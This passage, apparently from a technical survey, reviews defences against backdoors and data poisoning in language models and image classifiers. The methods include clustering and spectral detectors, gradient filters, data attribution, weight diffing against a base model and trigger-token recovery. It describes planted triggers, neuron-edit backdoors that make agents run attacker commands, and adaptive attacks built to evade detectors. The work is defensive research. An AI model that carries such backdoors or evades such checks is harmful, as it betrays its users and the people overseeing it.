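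K-means always produces two groups, as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, so the defender needs another test to decide whether either group is poisoned. One is the silhouette score, which compares each example's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the other. A score near 1 means the groups are far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The survey adds that clean and poisoned activations do not separate well when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel.

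Clean data can also look like two groups. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that its detectors had found in models nobody had attacked. Many sets of clean pictures got higher silhouette scores than sets containing pictures with a trigger.

A later method called SPECTRE first estimates how clean activations vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the activations so that ordinary variation is about the same in every direction. This would help detect the single poisoned example that spectral signatures missed above, because the clean examples differ only in their first number.

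Some variants check inputs while the trained model is in use, instead of searching the training data. *DUP*, by Hu, Ding and colleagues, combines an input's distance from clean activations with a spectral measure of how its activations change from layer to layer. They report an average AUC of 0.98 on text-classification tasks, using models trained on data in which 20% of the examples were poisoned. The defender needs a small set of clean examples.

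### Poison that does not stand apart

These methods assume that clean and poisoned examples form separate groups in the activations, a property called latent separability. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks designed to break this assumption. The paper compares them with six ordinary attacks, using 150 mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 for each, and measures the share of these pictures that four detectors removed. One detector, SCAn, tests statistically whether a class contains two groups.

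| Detector | Removed in the six ordinary attacks | Removed in the first adaptive attack | Removed in the second adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE looks like a nearly complete solution to ordinary attacks, but not to adaptive ones. After Qi and colleagues cleaned the data with each detector and retrained the model, the adaptive attacks still succeeded on between 62% and 97.5% of pictures containing the trigger. The attacker needed to control only a small part of the data and did not need access to the training program.

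Hiding the poisoned pictures made the first adaptive attack less effective. It succeeded 76.5% of the time before any defence, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack it was based on. Both attacks became easier to detect when the number of poisoned pictures rose to 1,000. Someone who already knew which pictures were poisoned could also still draw a boundary that partly separated them from the clean ones. The experiments leave open whether a better detector could find this remaining difference, but they show that a defender cannot assume poisoned and clean pictures will separate.

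### When the trigger is a natural feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) question whether poisoned examples are outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on these pictures tended to label anything with a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so a detector has no obvious reason to flag them rather than a genuine photograph of a cat in a hat.

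A trigger can exist even if nobody has altered the data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else the picture contains. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made classifiers more likely to label them as deer.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Every detector relies on such an assumption, and an attacker can try to violate it. Clustering relies on poisoned examples producing different activations from clean ones. Some other methods rely on the trigger being small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Others rely on poisoned examples not helping the model learn clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels may help.

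This argument limits what a defender can learn from the examples alone. If a dataset containing an attacker's hats were identical to one containing genuine hats, no test of the data could tell them apart, but a record of who supplied each picture might. A detector could also list the features that influence the model unusually strongly and leave a person to decide which are legitimate. A developer might well want that list to include features nobody planted, such as the tennis ball.

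Khaddaj and colleagues propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average score for the assigned label on examples with a feature, when *k* other examples with that feature are in the training set. The feature's strength at *k* is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of adding one more. For a backdoor to work, *g* has to rise from a low value without poison to a high value with all of it, so the strength must be large somewhere in between.

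The method estimates these effects by training 100,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then fitting a linear formula for how much each example's presence raises the score on each other example. Poisoned examples raise one another's scores, so the method searches for the group that does this most strongly. Over eight attacks, its AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of examples (20% in one case) restored accuracy on triggered pictures to 83–85%, close to normal.

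The assumption failed at first in one test where 5% of the training data was poisoned. Each model was trained on a random 50% of the data, and half of the poison was already enough to install the backdoor fully. Adding another poisoned example therefore changed nothing, and the measured strength was close to zero. The method's AUC was only 0.61, but training on random subsets of 30% raised it to 0.99.

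In the same tests, SPECTRE often left the backdoor working, though Qi and colleagues found that it removed nearly all the poisoned examples in ordinary attacks. The two groups used different models and attacks. A detection rate from one set-up is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work in another, even on the same photographs.

### Tracing a bad answer to its examples

Data attribution uses a single trained model to estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, because training 100,000 large language models to measure this directly is infeasible. A defender who sees a suspicious answer can use these estimates to rank the training examples by how much they contributed to it.

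The estimate uses gradients. An example's gradient tells the training program how to change each weight to make that example's text more likely. Write *g*_train for the gradient of a training example and *g*_bad for the gradient of the suspicious answer. An influence function scores the training example as

*g*_badᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*_train,

where the matrix *H*, the Hessian, records how the gradients themselves change as the weights move. For a model with billions of weights, *H* has far too many entries to compute. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, describe cheaper approximations, including a method called TracIn that leaves *H* out and uses the dot product *g*_bad·*g*_train.

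For a single matrix and a single token, this dot product has a simple form. If the training example has activations *a* and calls for the output change *d*, and the bad answer has activations *a*′ and calls for the change *d*′, the score is

(*a*·*a*′)(*d*·*d*′).

A training example scores highly if its activations overlap with those of the bad answer and training on it moves the output in a similar direction. The same overlap determines how far the effect of a training step spreads to other inputs.

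The approximations don't always find a backdoor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 instruction-following examples, 5% of them poisoned, in which the defender starts from a prompt that has set off the backdoor. Methods based on ordinary gradients did badly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. With a method that uses gradients of the model's internal representations, nearly 100% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

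The ranking also depends on how the defender measures the bad behaviour. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested attribution on the public model Qwen3-8B. In its backdoor test, the trigger led to a wrong answer only in certain contexts, so attribution had to separate harmful examples from harmless ones that contained the same trigger. In another test, some examples had wrong answers and others had explanations that didn't match, and the choice of measure determined which fault attribution found.

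*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports their claim. An auditor who accuses a data supplier of poisoning should therefore list every method she tried. The best confirmation is to delete the suspected examples, retrain and see whether the behaviour disappears, which is often affordable for a fine-tune.

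A defender also has to see the bad behaviour before she can trace it to the training data. If she hasn't found the trigger, she has no suspicious answer to trace.

### Filters for fine-tuning data

Spectral signatures and activation clustering examine training data one class at a time, but most text used to train language models, such as conversations and web pages, has no class labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code by grouping the examples by label. The attacks it tested succeeded every time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

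Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, avoid the problem by scoring each example separately. They compute its gradient for the model's final matrix, which turns the last activations into a score for each possible next token. They take the 16 largest singular values from a part of this gradient and divide each by their sum to get shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆. The score is the normalized entropy

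−Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ / log 16.

The score is 0 if the gradient acts in a single direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. If it is spread equally over four, the score is log 4/log 16 = 0.5. Zhao and colleagues expected poisoned examples to score higher because they teach the model both to do its normal task and to respond to a trigger.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical writing style. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the retrained models never showed the payload. The filter also caught every poisoned example when they varied the poisoned share from 1% to 90%.

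The method wrongly flagged clean examples much more often on some datasets than on others. On WebQA, the published scores imply a false-positive rate of about 8–10%, with clean examples making up more than 40% of those flagged. On FreebaseQA, the false-positive rate was about 0.02–0.04%. A rival method that clusters gradients missed 10–11% of the poison on WebQA but flagged almost no clean examples. Every attack used the same payload, an invitation to click a malicious link added to an otherwise normal answer. That payload fits the explanation of why poison has a high score, so the results are weaker evidence about payloads that replace the answer or change its tone.

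Another way to filter training data is by the direction in which each example would push the model. Reddy and colleagues compare an example's gradient with the gradients of known harmful answers, using compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of layers. They tested this on 6,000 insecure programs of the kind that makes models broadly hostile and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In that test, the harmful answers were hostile answers unrelated to programming, from a model already trained on the insecure programs. The AUC for picking out the insecure programs was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model, where guessing would score 0.5.

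Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 processors. Removing the 20% of examples closest to unsafe answers lowered the success rate of a standard attack on the model's safety training by up to 22%. This filtering worked better than asking a language model to judge each example.

Nobody is known to have planted those examples. Many looked harmless, such as failed attempts to run a tool or arithmetic problems set in a story. Reddy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 carefully chosen harmless examples made an attack succeed more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% for random ones. The chosen examples tended to be lists and mathematics questions. As with the tennis ball, a developer can use a gradient filter to find out that an example has an unwanted effect, but not whether anyone intended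 it.

### Poison that the filters miss

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) extended subliminal learning to ordinary instructions, creating poisoned training data with almost no visible sign of its purpose. They asked a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while giving very short answers to ordinary requests. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or that another language model rated as favourable to it. One remaining answer described an API as "A software intermediary."

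Models fine-tuned on these answers, even those from a different family than the teacher, still acquired the preference. When asked for a favourite, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct named Reagan 74% of the time and Qwen3-14B did so 96%. The rate was zero after training on clean answers.

Draganov and colleagues first confirmed that word counts and a language model acting as a judge could stop standard poisoning attacks. Neither defense stopped the attack they were studying, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. Paraphrasing every answer with another model did not reliably stop it either. They also trained a classifier on the poisoned data itself to label examples as clean or as poisoned for one of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

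Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE also failed. However, Draganov and colleagues ran them on a separate, general-purpose language model's summaries of the text, while the original methods use the activations of a model trained on the poison. The result therefore rules out a version of these detectors that takes less compute, but leaves the original version untested.

The attack requires poisoning a large share of the dataset. In most experiments the whole dataset was poisoned, and success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000. The attack is a serious risk for someone who gets a complete fine-tuning set from one supplier, but a few hundred poisoned examples in a huge web corpus would probably do very little.

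### A few hundred documents among billions

An attacker can plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger by adding as few as 250 documents to a large pre-training dataset. The filters described above have been shown to work on datasets with a much higher share of poisoned examples. The lowest share in the GradSentry tests was 1%, about 6,000 times the share of poisoned text in the training data of the largest model that learned a backdoor from 250 documents. Zhao and colleagues say that using their filter for pre-training needs further research. Their perfect detection rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many of 250 poisoned documents a developer would find in a web corpus.

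Even if the filter found all 250 poisoned documents, false alarms would far outnumber them, as in the library of a million models. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, about the best GradSentry achieved on question-answering data, it would also flag 200,000 clean documents in a corpus of a billion.

A developer might accept the false alarms and delete everything the filter flags. Losing 200,000 documents out of a billion would hardly matter, unless they included most of the text on some rare subject. At the 8–10% rate on WebQA, however, she would lose 80 to 100 million. She can tolerate more false alarms than an investigator trying to prove that somebody poisoned the data, because she doesn't need to know which deletions were justified.

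The computation is more manageable. At the speed that Reddy and colleagues report, eight processors would need about 44 days to score a billion examples, and developers of large models have thousands of processors. Web documents would take more time to score because they are often longer than fine-tuning examples.

Spectral signatures are more limited because they depend on how much the poison changes the overall variation in activations. To meet the condition Tran and colleagues proved, the average activations of 250 poisoned documents in a billion would have to be about 4,900*σ* from the clean ones, compared with 11*σ* when 5% of a class is poisoned. The condition is stricter than necessary, so the exact numbers matter little, but poison is always harder to detect this way when it makes up a smaller share of the data.

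The defender can raise the share of tampered documents by dividing the corpus into groups, for instance by website or by unusual phrases. If all 250 tampered documents were in a group of 5,000, they would again make up 5% of it. An attacker can respond by spreading the documents over many sites and subjects, but if the same trigger has to appear in every document, the defender may still be able to group them by it.

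Searching for examples of the bad behaviour may not be enough to find tampered data. Hu and colleagues taught agents to run an attacker's command, using some documents that only stated the link between trigger and payload as a fact. The agents later acted on that link.

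## Comparing a suspect model with its trusted original

A buyer who never sees the training data can often get the base model that the suspect came from. Developers of many fine-tuned models name the base, and anyone can download the popular base models. Subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's gives the weight difference, written Δ*W* for a matrix *W*. This difference shows how the weights changed between the two models, which may be due to honest fine-tuning, tampering or both.

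### The weight difference and some simple checks

The defender first checks which weight matrices differ from the original. Differences alone are weak evidence of tampering, because fine-tuning changes most matrices, and so does quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. If the seller has named the wrong base model, the differences are large everywhere and don't help find tampering.

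The next step is to see how the change is distributed within each matrix. Each row of a matrix produces one number of the output, so the norm of a row in the difference matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) measures how much the weights that produce that number changed. The singular values of the difference matrix measure the size of the change along a set of perpendicular directions. A rank-one change has only one nonzero singular value, however many rows it changes.

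The table compares three changes to a 4×4 matrix. The squared entries of each change add up to 0.16, so all three have the same overall size.

| Change | Row norms | Singular values |
|---|---|---|
| One row of 0.2s, zeros elsewhere | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 in every position | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 in every position, with all rows perpendicular | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

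The row norms distinguish the first change from the other two, and the singular values distinguish the third. A fine-tune stored as a LoRA adapter resembles the second change because an adapter has low rank by design, so a few dominant singular values are normal in a legitimate fine-tune.

In a matrix with thousands of rows, the defender can look for outliers by converting each row norm to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above the average row norm. The same check is also useful for columns, because an edit may be confined to a single column, which holds the weights that act on one input number.

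### Few large changes or many small ones

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2026) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with its own row or column in each of a few matrices. The team tested the method, called Lazarus, on three open-weight models with 8 to 31 billion weights. When the trigger appeared, the altered model issued a command chosen by the attacker, which an agent with access to a computer would then run.

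Microsoft researchers advise websites that host models to compare every upload with its declared base. They write that fine-tuning and quantization change weights broadly, while backdoored neurons change a few weight vectors by a lot. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft wants its customers to repeat the comparison after each update, which would catch an edit made to a model that had already passed. It also quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires the original weights.

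The published detection results come from tests without a reference model. Zeng and colleagues collected 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints and had two AI systems inspect each checkpoint for up to two hours. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of the edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged one unedited checkpoint, but it reached no decision on the other 102 unedited ones. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 64 of the edited checkpoints, misclassified 47 others as unedited, and correctly classified 96 of the unedited ones.

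A statistical classifier trained on measurements of the neurons in the last layer correctly flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints held back for testing. It also wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 9.7%. At those rates, scanning a library of a million models that included 100 tampered ones would produce about 91 true alarms and 97,000 false ones.

Even that false-positive rate depended on knowing the attack. A version that only looked for neurons with unusually large or small norms caught just as many edited checkpoints but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Adding three measurements based on how Lazarus edits are made reduced this to 3. Clean models evidently contain some unusual neurons too. Those neurons should also be in the base model, so subtracting the base should remove most of them. Comparing the two models should therefore work better than scanning the suspect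 alone, though how much better is unknown.

The test checkpoints also contained the same kind of edit as the training checkpoints, in the same three models. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objects that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an edit designed to evade it.

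### What an honest fine-tune looks like

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) tests the contrast between broad and narrow changes on a small scale, comparing three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the original. One has a backdoor edited directly into its weights, one has a backdoor added by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, and one is a benign fine-tune made with the same kind of LoRA adapter.

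| Change to the model | Matrices changed | Share of all weights in those matrices | Highest row z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | 3 | 2.35% | 20.43 |
| Poisoned fine-tune | 196 | 87.7% | 14.64 |
| Honest fine-tune | 196 | 87.7% | 14.08 |

The direct edit stands out because it changes only three matrices, which is consistent with Microsoft's advice. The poisoned fine-tune looks almost exactly like the honest one, even though it used twice as many examples. We can't tell from the table how typical these figures are, since it includes only one model of each kind, but the similarity makes sense. An attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a model uses the same training program as an honest developer, and that program changes weights broadly whatever the examples contain. Checking whether changes are broad or narrow is therefore useful for detecting direct edits but of little help with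 malicious fine-tunes.

Tanveer's rule treated any row with a z-score above 3 as an outlier, and it flagged all three models. That threshold is very low for this purpose. If row norms followed a normal distribution, about 0.135% of them would exceed it by chance. That is five or six rows in a matrix with 4,096 rows, and about 1,000 rows across 196 such matrices.

A high z-score also doesn't mean that the change was large. Suppose only one of a matrix's *n* rows changed, and its norm in the difference is *r*. The average norm is *r*/*n* and the standard deviation is *r*√(*n* − 1)/*n*, so the z-score of the changed row is

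(*r* − *r*/*n*) / (*r*√(*n* − 1)/*n*) = √(*n* − 1).

When only one row of a matrix changes, the size of the change, *r*, cancels out of that row's z-score, leaving √(*n* − 1) for a matrix with *n* rows. Tanveer reports a z-score of 226.27 for a backdoor in the 2.8-billion-weight model Phi-2. Phi-2's embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for each token, has 51,200 rows, and √51,199 is 226.27. The score therefore shows that a single row changed, but not by how much. An honest developer who adjusted the row for one token would get the same score.

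The Phi-2 example is still a good argument for comparing weights. The edit altered about 0.0002% of them and never changed the model's most likely next token on eight ordinary prompts, but subtracting the original weights from the edited ones immediately exposed the changed rows. However, two other models that Tanveer had altered reached z-scores of 92 and 105 even though their intended payload never appeared in the test.

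Tanveer also built a scanner, Neural Sentinel, which combines weight comparison with several tests that run the model. It labels a model "backdoored" only if an input makes the model produce something like a request to run a program or download a file. It labels a model "suspicious" on weaker evidence, including any anomaly in the weights. Among 22 models, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labeled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", and none "clean".

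A "suspicious" verdict from this scanner is therefore almost no evidence that a model was changed. Clean models received it too, largely because rare and special tokens produce activations unlike those of ordinary text. The stronger verdict produced no false alarms on the 17 clean models, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 16%, and Tanveer had refined the rule on these same models. Most of the scans also ran without a reference, so they did not test weight comparison.

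### From changed weights to a trigger word

Norms can show that a matrix changed but not what the change is for. The embedding matrix is an exception because each row belongs to one token, so an unusual row identifies a word. *Fine-mixing* (2022), which Khilar summarizes, scored each word in BERT, an early language model, by dividing the change in the word's row by the logarithm of the word's frequency. Trigger words scored about 0.44 and ordinary words less than 0.1.

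A backdoor can work without any change to the embedding matrix, and the matrices in later layers have no row for each token. Khilar's method extends the idea to these later matrices by measuring how strongly the weight difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The salience of token *k* at layer *l* is

*s*ₗ(*k*) = the average of |Δ*W* *x*ₗ(*k*)| over a group of matrices in that layer,

where *x*ₗ(*k*) is the list of activations that represents the token when it reaches those matrices, and the bars mean the length of the resulting list.

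The representation *x*ₗ(*k*) comes from the base model. Khilar placed each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", recorded the activations that reached each matrix, and averaged them over the five openings. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the defender can reuse the results for every later suspect with the same base. The defender never runs the suspect, which is an advantage if running it might be dangerous. Using the token's embedding at every layer would be simpler but less accurate, because each layer transforms the token further. In one set of 12 models whose backdoors had left little trace in the earliest layers, the method found the right word in 8 using embeddings and in all 12 using measured activations.

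A trigger should have high salience because a training step has the most effect on inputs whose activations overlap with those it trained on. Every poisoned example contains the trigger, and the model has to learn to respond to it, so many training steps change how the model responds to the trigger's activations.

### Removing what all fine-tunes share

The raw salience scores mostly reflect the base model, because some tokens lie along directions that every fine-tune changes. Khilar removes this shared pattern in two steps. The reference that the method subtracts from the suspect is itself a clean fine-tune of the base. The defender then needs at least five more clean fine-tunes, which form ten pairs. Subtracting one member of each pair from the other gives ten examples of how two innocent models differ. If *m*ₗ(*k*) is the average salience of token *k* over these pairs and *t*ₗ(*k*) is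 the standard deviation, the final score is

*z*ₗ(*k*) = (*s*ₗ(*k*) − *m*ₗ(*k*)) / *t*ₗ(*k*).

Suppose the word "the" has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect, and its average over the clean pairs is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its score is 1. If "ledger" has a salience of 3.0, but its clean average is 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its score is 10. Standardizing salience therefore moves "ledger" above "the" in the ranking. A token whose salience hardly varies among clean models would get a very large score from a tiny change, so Khilar sets a minimum for the standard deviation.

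On three triggers for which Khilar tried both versions, the standardized score found all three and the raw score found none.

The method examines two groups of matrices in each of five early layers, for a total of ten sites. One group feeds attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, and the other feeds the part that processes each token separately. A trigger may leave its trace at only one site, so each token's final score is its highest across all ten. Taking the highest score also raises the scores of tokens that aren't triggers, so Khilar takes the same maximum for the clean pairs and compares the suspect model's scores with those. Looking for tokens that scored high at many sites worked less well, because close variants of the trigger word tended to score high at the same sites.

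Finally, the method discards punctuation and fragments with fewer than three letters, then returns the top remaining token. It would therefore miss a trigger made only of digits.

In the capital-cities model, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" consists of the tokens "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without any information about the phrase. Khilar suggests that an auditor could then test the obvious completions, though "Quartz" is not an obvious one. Even so, knowing one of the four tokens cuts the time needed to try every possibility, at a billion phrases a second, from 185 years to less than a week.

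A defender who has recovered one token of the trigger phrase may not need the rest. In six other backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt cut the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05 without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. In the worst case, the rate was still 0.23.

### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar committed to the method in writing before testing it on new triggers. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded in all six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because even the clean versions answered only 57% of questions correctly.

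The training data made this harder by including decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which share a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases in the fine-tune would often have returned a word from a decoy, which Khilar counted as a failure.

If the 14 models were independent, the result would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 81%. But they contain only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several models on each trigger from different random starting points. Six successes out of six are compatible with a rate as low as 61%. All six triggers also have the same form, two uncommon words and a colon. Two of them had already been used in choosing which layers to read, so the eight SmolLM2 models are the cleanest test.

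The same scores can also help with the simpler task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score of any held-out clean model and, after correcting for the size of each model's weight difference, detected every backdoored model in the test. The lowest-scoring backdoored model scored 2.2 times the threshold for SmolLM2 and 1.34 times for Qwen, whose threshold came from a single clean model.

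### What the method reads and where it fails

The scores are based on a trace that training left in the weights, but the weights that carry this trace are not necessarily the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In three models, removing the behaviour required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers respectively. Similarly, Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that the place where tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will change it. Conversely, in one Qwen model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor no longer worked. A word with a high score therefore still has to be tested to find out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

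The evidence is also narrow. It comes from a preprint by one independent researcher. The main tests used only models with 0.5 billion weights or fewer, all trained on the same artificial task with the same payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, far more than many poisoning attacks need, and a rarer trigger might leave a weaker trace. In an early experiment on a model with 1.5 billion weights, the raw score ranked the trigger word only between 370th and 666th, and Khilar never tried the standardized score at that size. Detectors trained on labelled adapters have done much worse on larger models, so this method might too.

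Khilar also tried to evade detection, simulating attackers who knew progressively more about the method. The method still named the trigger in 12 of 14 models in one test of the simpler attempts and 10 of 12 in another. On SmolLM2, the misses all came from the trigger "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned "hawk" or "folder".

The method named no trigger token in any of the 16 models trained by one kind of adaptive attacker, and it failed on all eight trained by another. The backdoor kept an attack success rate of 1.00 in eight of the first attacker's models and in all of the second's. The second attacker's models also kept their normal accuracy on ordinary questions. These results come from only one or two training runs per setting, but an attacker needs only one successful run.

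In each of the eight models in the second group, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the sites, but another token had the highest score overall. A method that reported the top token from every site would have included the trigger. It would also give the auditor about ten words to check for every model, clean or not, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. Another attempted fix, which scaled each site's scores by how high a clean model scored there, reduced successes on ordinary backdoors from eight out of eight to three.

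Khilar tried three rules for choosing which layers to read, all based on the size of the suspect's weight changes. Adaptive attackers defeated two of them, and Khilar expects the third to fail against a more patient attacker. The attacker produces the suspect's weights, so any rule based on them gives the attacker some control over which layers the defender reads. The final version reads the same early layers in almost every case. This is harder to manipulate, but an attacker who knows the rule also knows which layers the defender ignores.

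Even a better statistic could miss some backdoors, since cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs weights directly can hide them from any efficient test. Khilar's method is more likely to work against attackers who have to install the backdoor by fine-tuning.

### Comparing what the two models compute

Other methods for comparing a fine-tune with its base also run the suspect model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) monitors prompts using the singular directions of the weight difference. A prompt that activates one of these directions unusually strongly may be activating something the fine-tune added. According to Khilar, the method flags between 56% and 100% of prompts that contain a trigger and at most 1% of ordinary prompts.

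These rates are for prompts rather than models. A company could use such a monitor to block an attack as it happens, without first finding the trigger. On a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day, a 1% false-positive rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. Zhong and Raghunathan say the method detects only behaviours that appear in its calibration data, the sample of prompts used to set it up. They also found that results varied a lot between models when they did not subtract the base, which supports Khilar's finding that the base dominates the raw scores.

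A crosscoder is a small network that compares two models' activations rather than their weights. It learns to describe both sets of activations with one shared list of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. A feature that matters in the fine-tuned model but not in the base may be something that fine-tuning added. *Scaling Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) gives an idea of the resources required, which Khilar puts at about 100 million tokens of text run through both models and tens of hours on a graphics processor. If the text never contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor never becomes active, and the crosscoder has no examples of it to learn from.

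Crosscoders can also find differences that don't exist. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder, Dumas and Nanda, 2025) identifies two faults in how crosscoders learn that can make a feature seem new when the base model already had it. The paper also reports that a norm-based score analysts had used to pick out new features was an artifact of the crosscoder's training and did not predict which features affected behaviour. Khilar cites this result as a warning against reading too much into any norm, including the one in the salience formula.

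Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to interpret weight differences, which could in principle give an auditor a description of what a fine-tune changed. Khilar reports that the method recovered none of 100 triggers.

| Method | What it needs besides the suspect and its base | Runs the suspect? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row norms and singular values, as Tanveer used them | Nothing | No | Flagged a direct edit, a poisoned fine-tune and an honest one |
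| Khilar's token scores | Six clean fine-tunes of the base, one of them as the reference | No | Named a trigger token in 14 of 14 models, and in none against two adaptive attackers |
| *Watch the Weights* | Calibration prompts | Yes | Flagged 56–100% of triggered prompts |
| Crosscoders | About 100 million tokens of text | Yes | A list of features that differ, some of them wrongly |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | A model trained to interpret differences | Yes | Recovered 0 of 100 triggers |

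The results in the table come from different models, triggers and tasks, and Khilar did not run any of the rival methods on the same backdoors. Scores of 14 out of 14 and 0 out of 100 therefore don't show that one method is better, since the second test may have been harder.

Takehi and colleagues concluded in a 2026 blog post that a leading general-purpose language model could not read a fine-tune's weights well enough to say what the fine-tune had been trained to do. GPT-6 Astra did identify 73% of the Lazarus edits without a reference, but it only had to notice that a few neurons looked wrong. Fine-tuning makes small changes to nearly every matrix, and working out from those changes what the model was taught is much harder.

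## Classifying a model from weight statistics alone

A defender can learn what tampered weights tend to look like even if she can't tell what a given set of weights was trained to do. She trains many models of one design, about half of them with backdoors, and reduces each model's weights to a list of numbers, called features. She then fits a classifier, a small program that learns to predict from the features whether a model has a backdoor, and applies it to the suspect model. She doesn't need to run the suspect model or know what the trigger might be.

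### Which features help

In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that the tampered models in a set of image classifiers did not have noticeably larger weights than the clean ones, although one might expect them to because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. When the norms of each model's weight matrices were averaged, the results for clean and tampered models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than chance. However, a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, classified about 64% of unseen models correctly when it received the norm of every matrix separately, so the pattern of norms across a model did contain information about tampering.

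Reese and colleagues describe a longer list of features used by a team at ICSI, a research institute in Berkeley. For each layer, the list includes the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread and skew of the weights, several norms, and the singular values. The team sometimes also computed these features for each channel, because an average over the whole layer can hide a change in one part of it.

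### Why the order of the neurons must not matter

Two models can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, a small network might have two neurons between its input and its output. Its first matrix, *W*₁, has one row for each neuron, (3, 1) and (0, 2), and its second, *W*₂, is (5, −4). For the input (1, 1), the neurons produce 4 and 2, and the output is 5 × 4 − 4 × 2 = 12. If we swap the two rows of *W*₁ and the two entries of *W*₂, the neurons produce 2 and 4 and the output is still 12, but the top-left weight of *W*₁ has changed from 3 to 0.

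In general, let *P* be a matrix that reorders the neurons, and let *σ* be the function each neuron applies to its own number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Then

*W*₂*P*ᵀ *σ*(*P* *W*₁ *x*) = *W*₂ *σ*(*W*₁ *x*),

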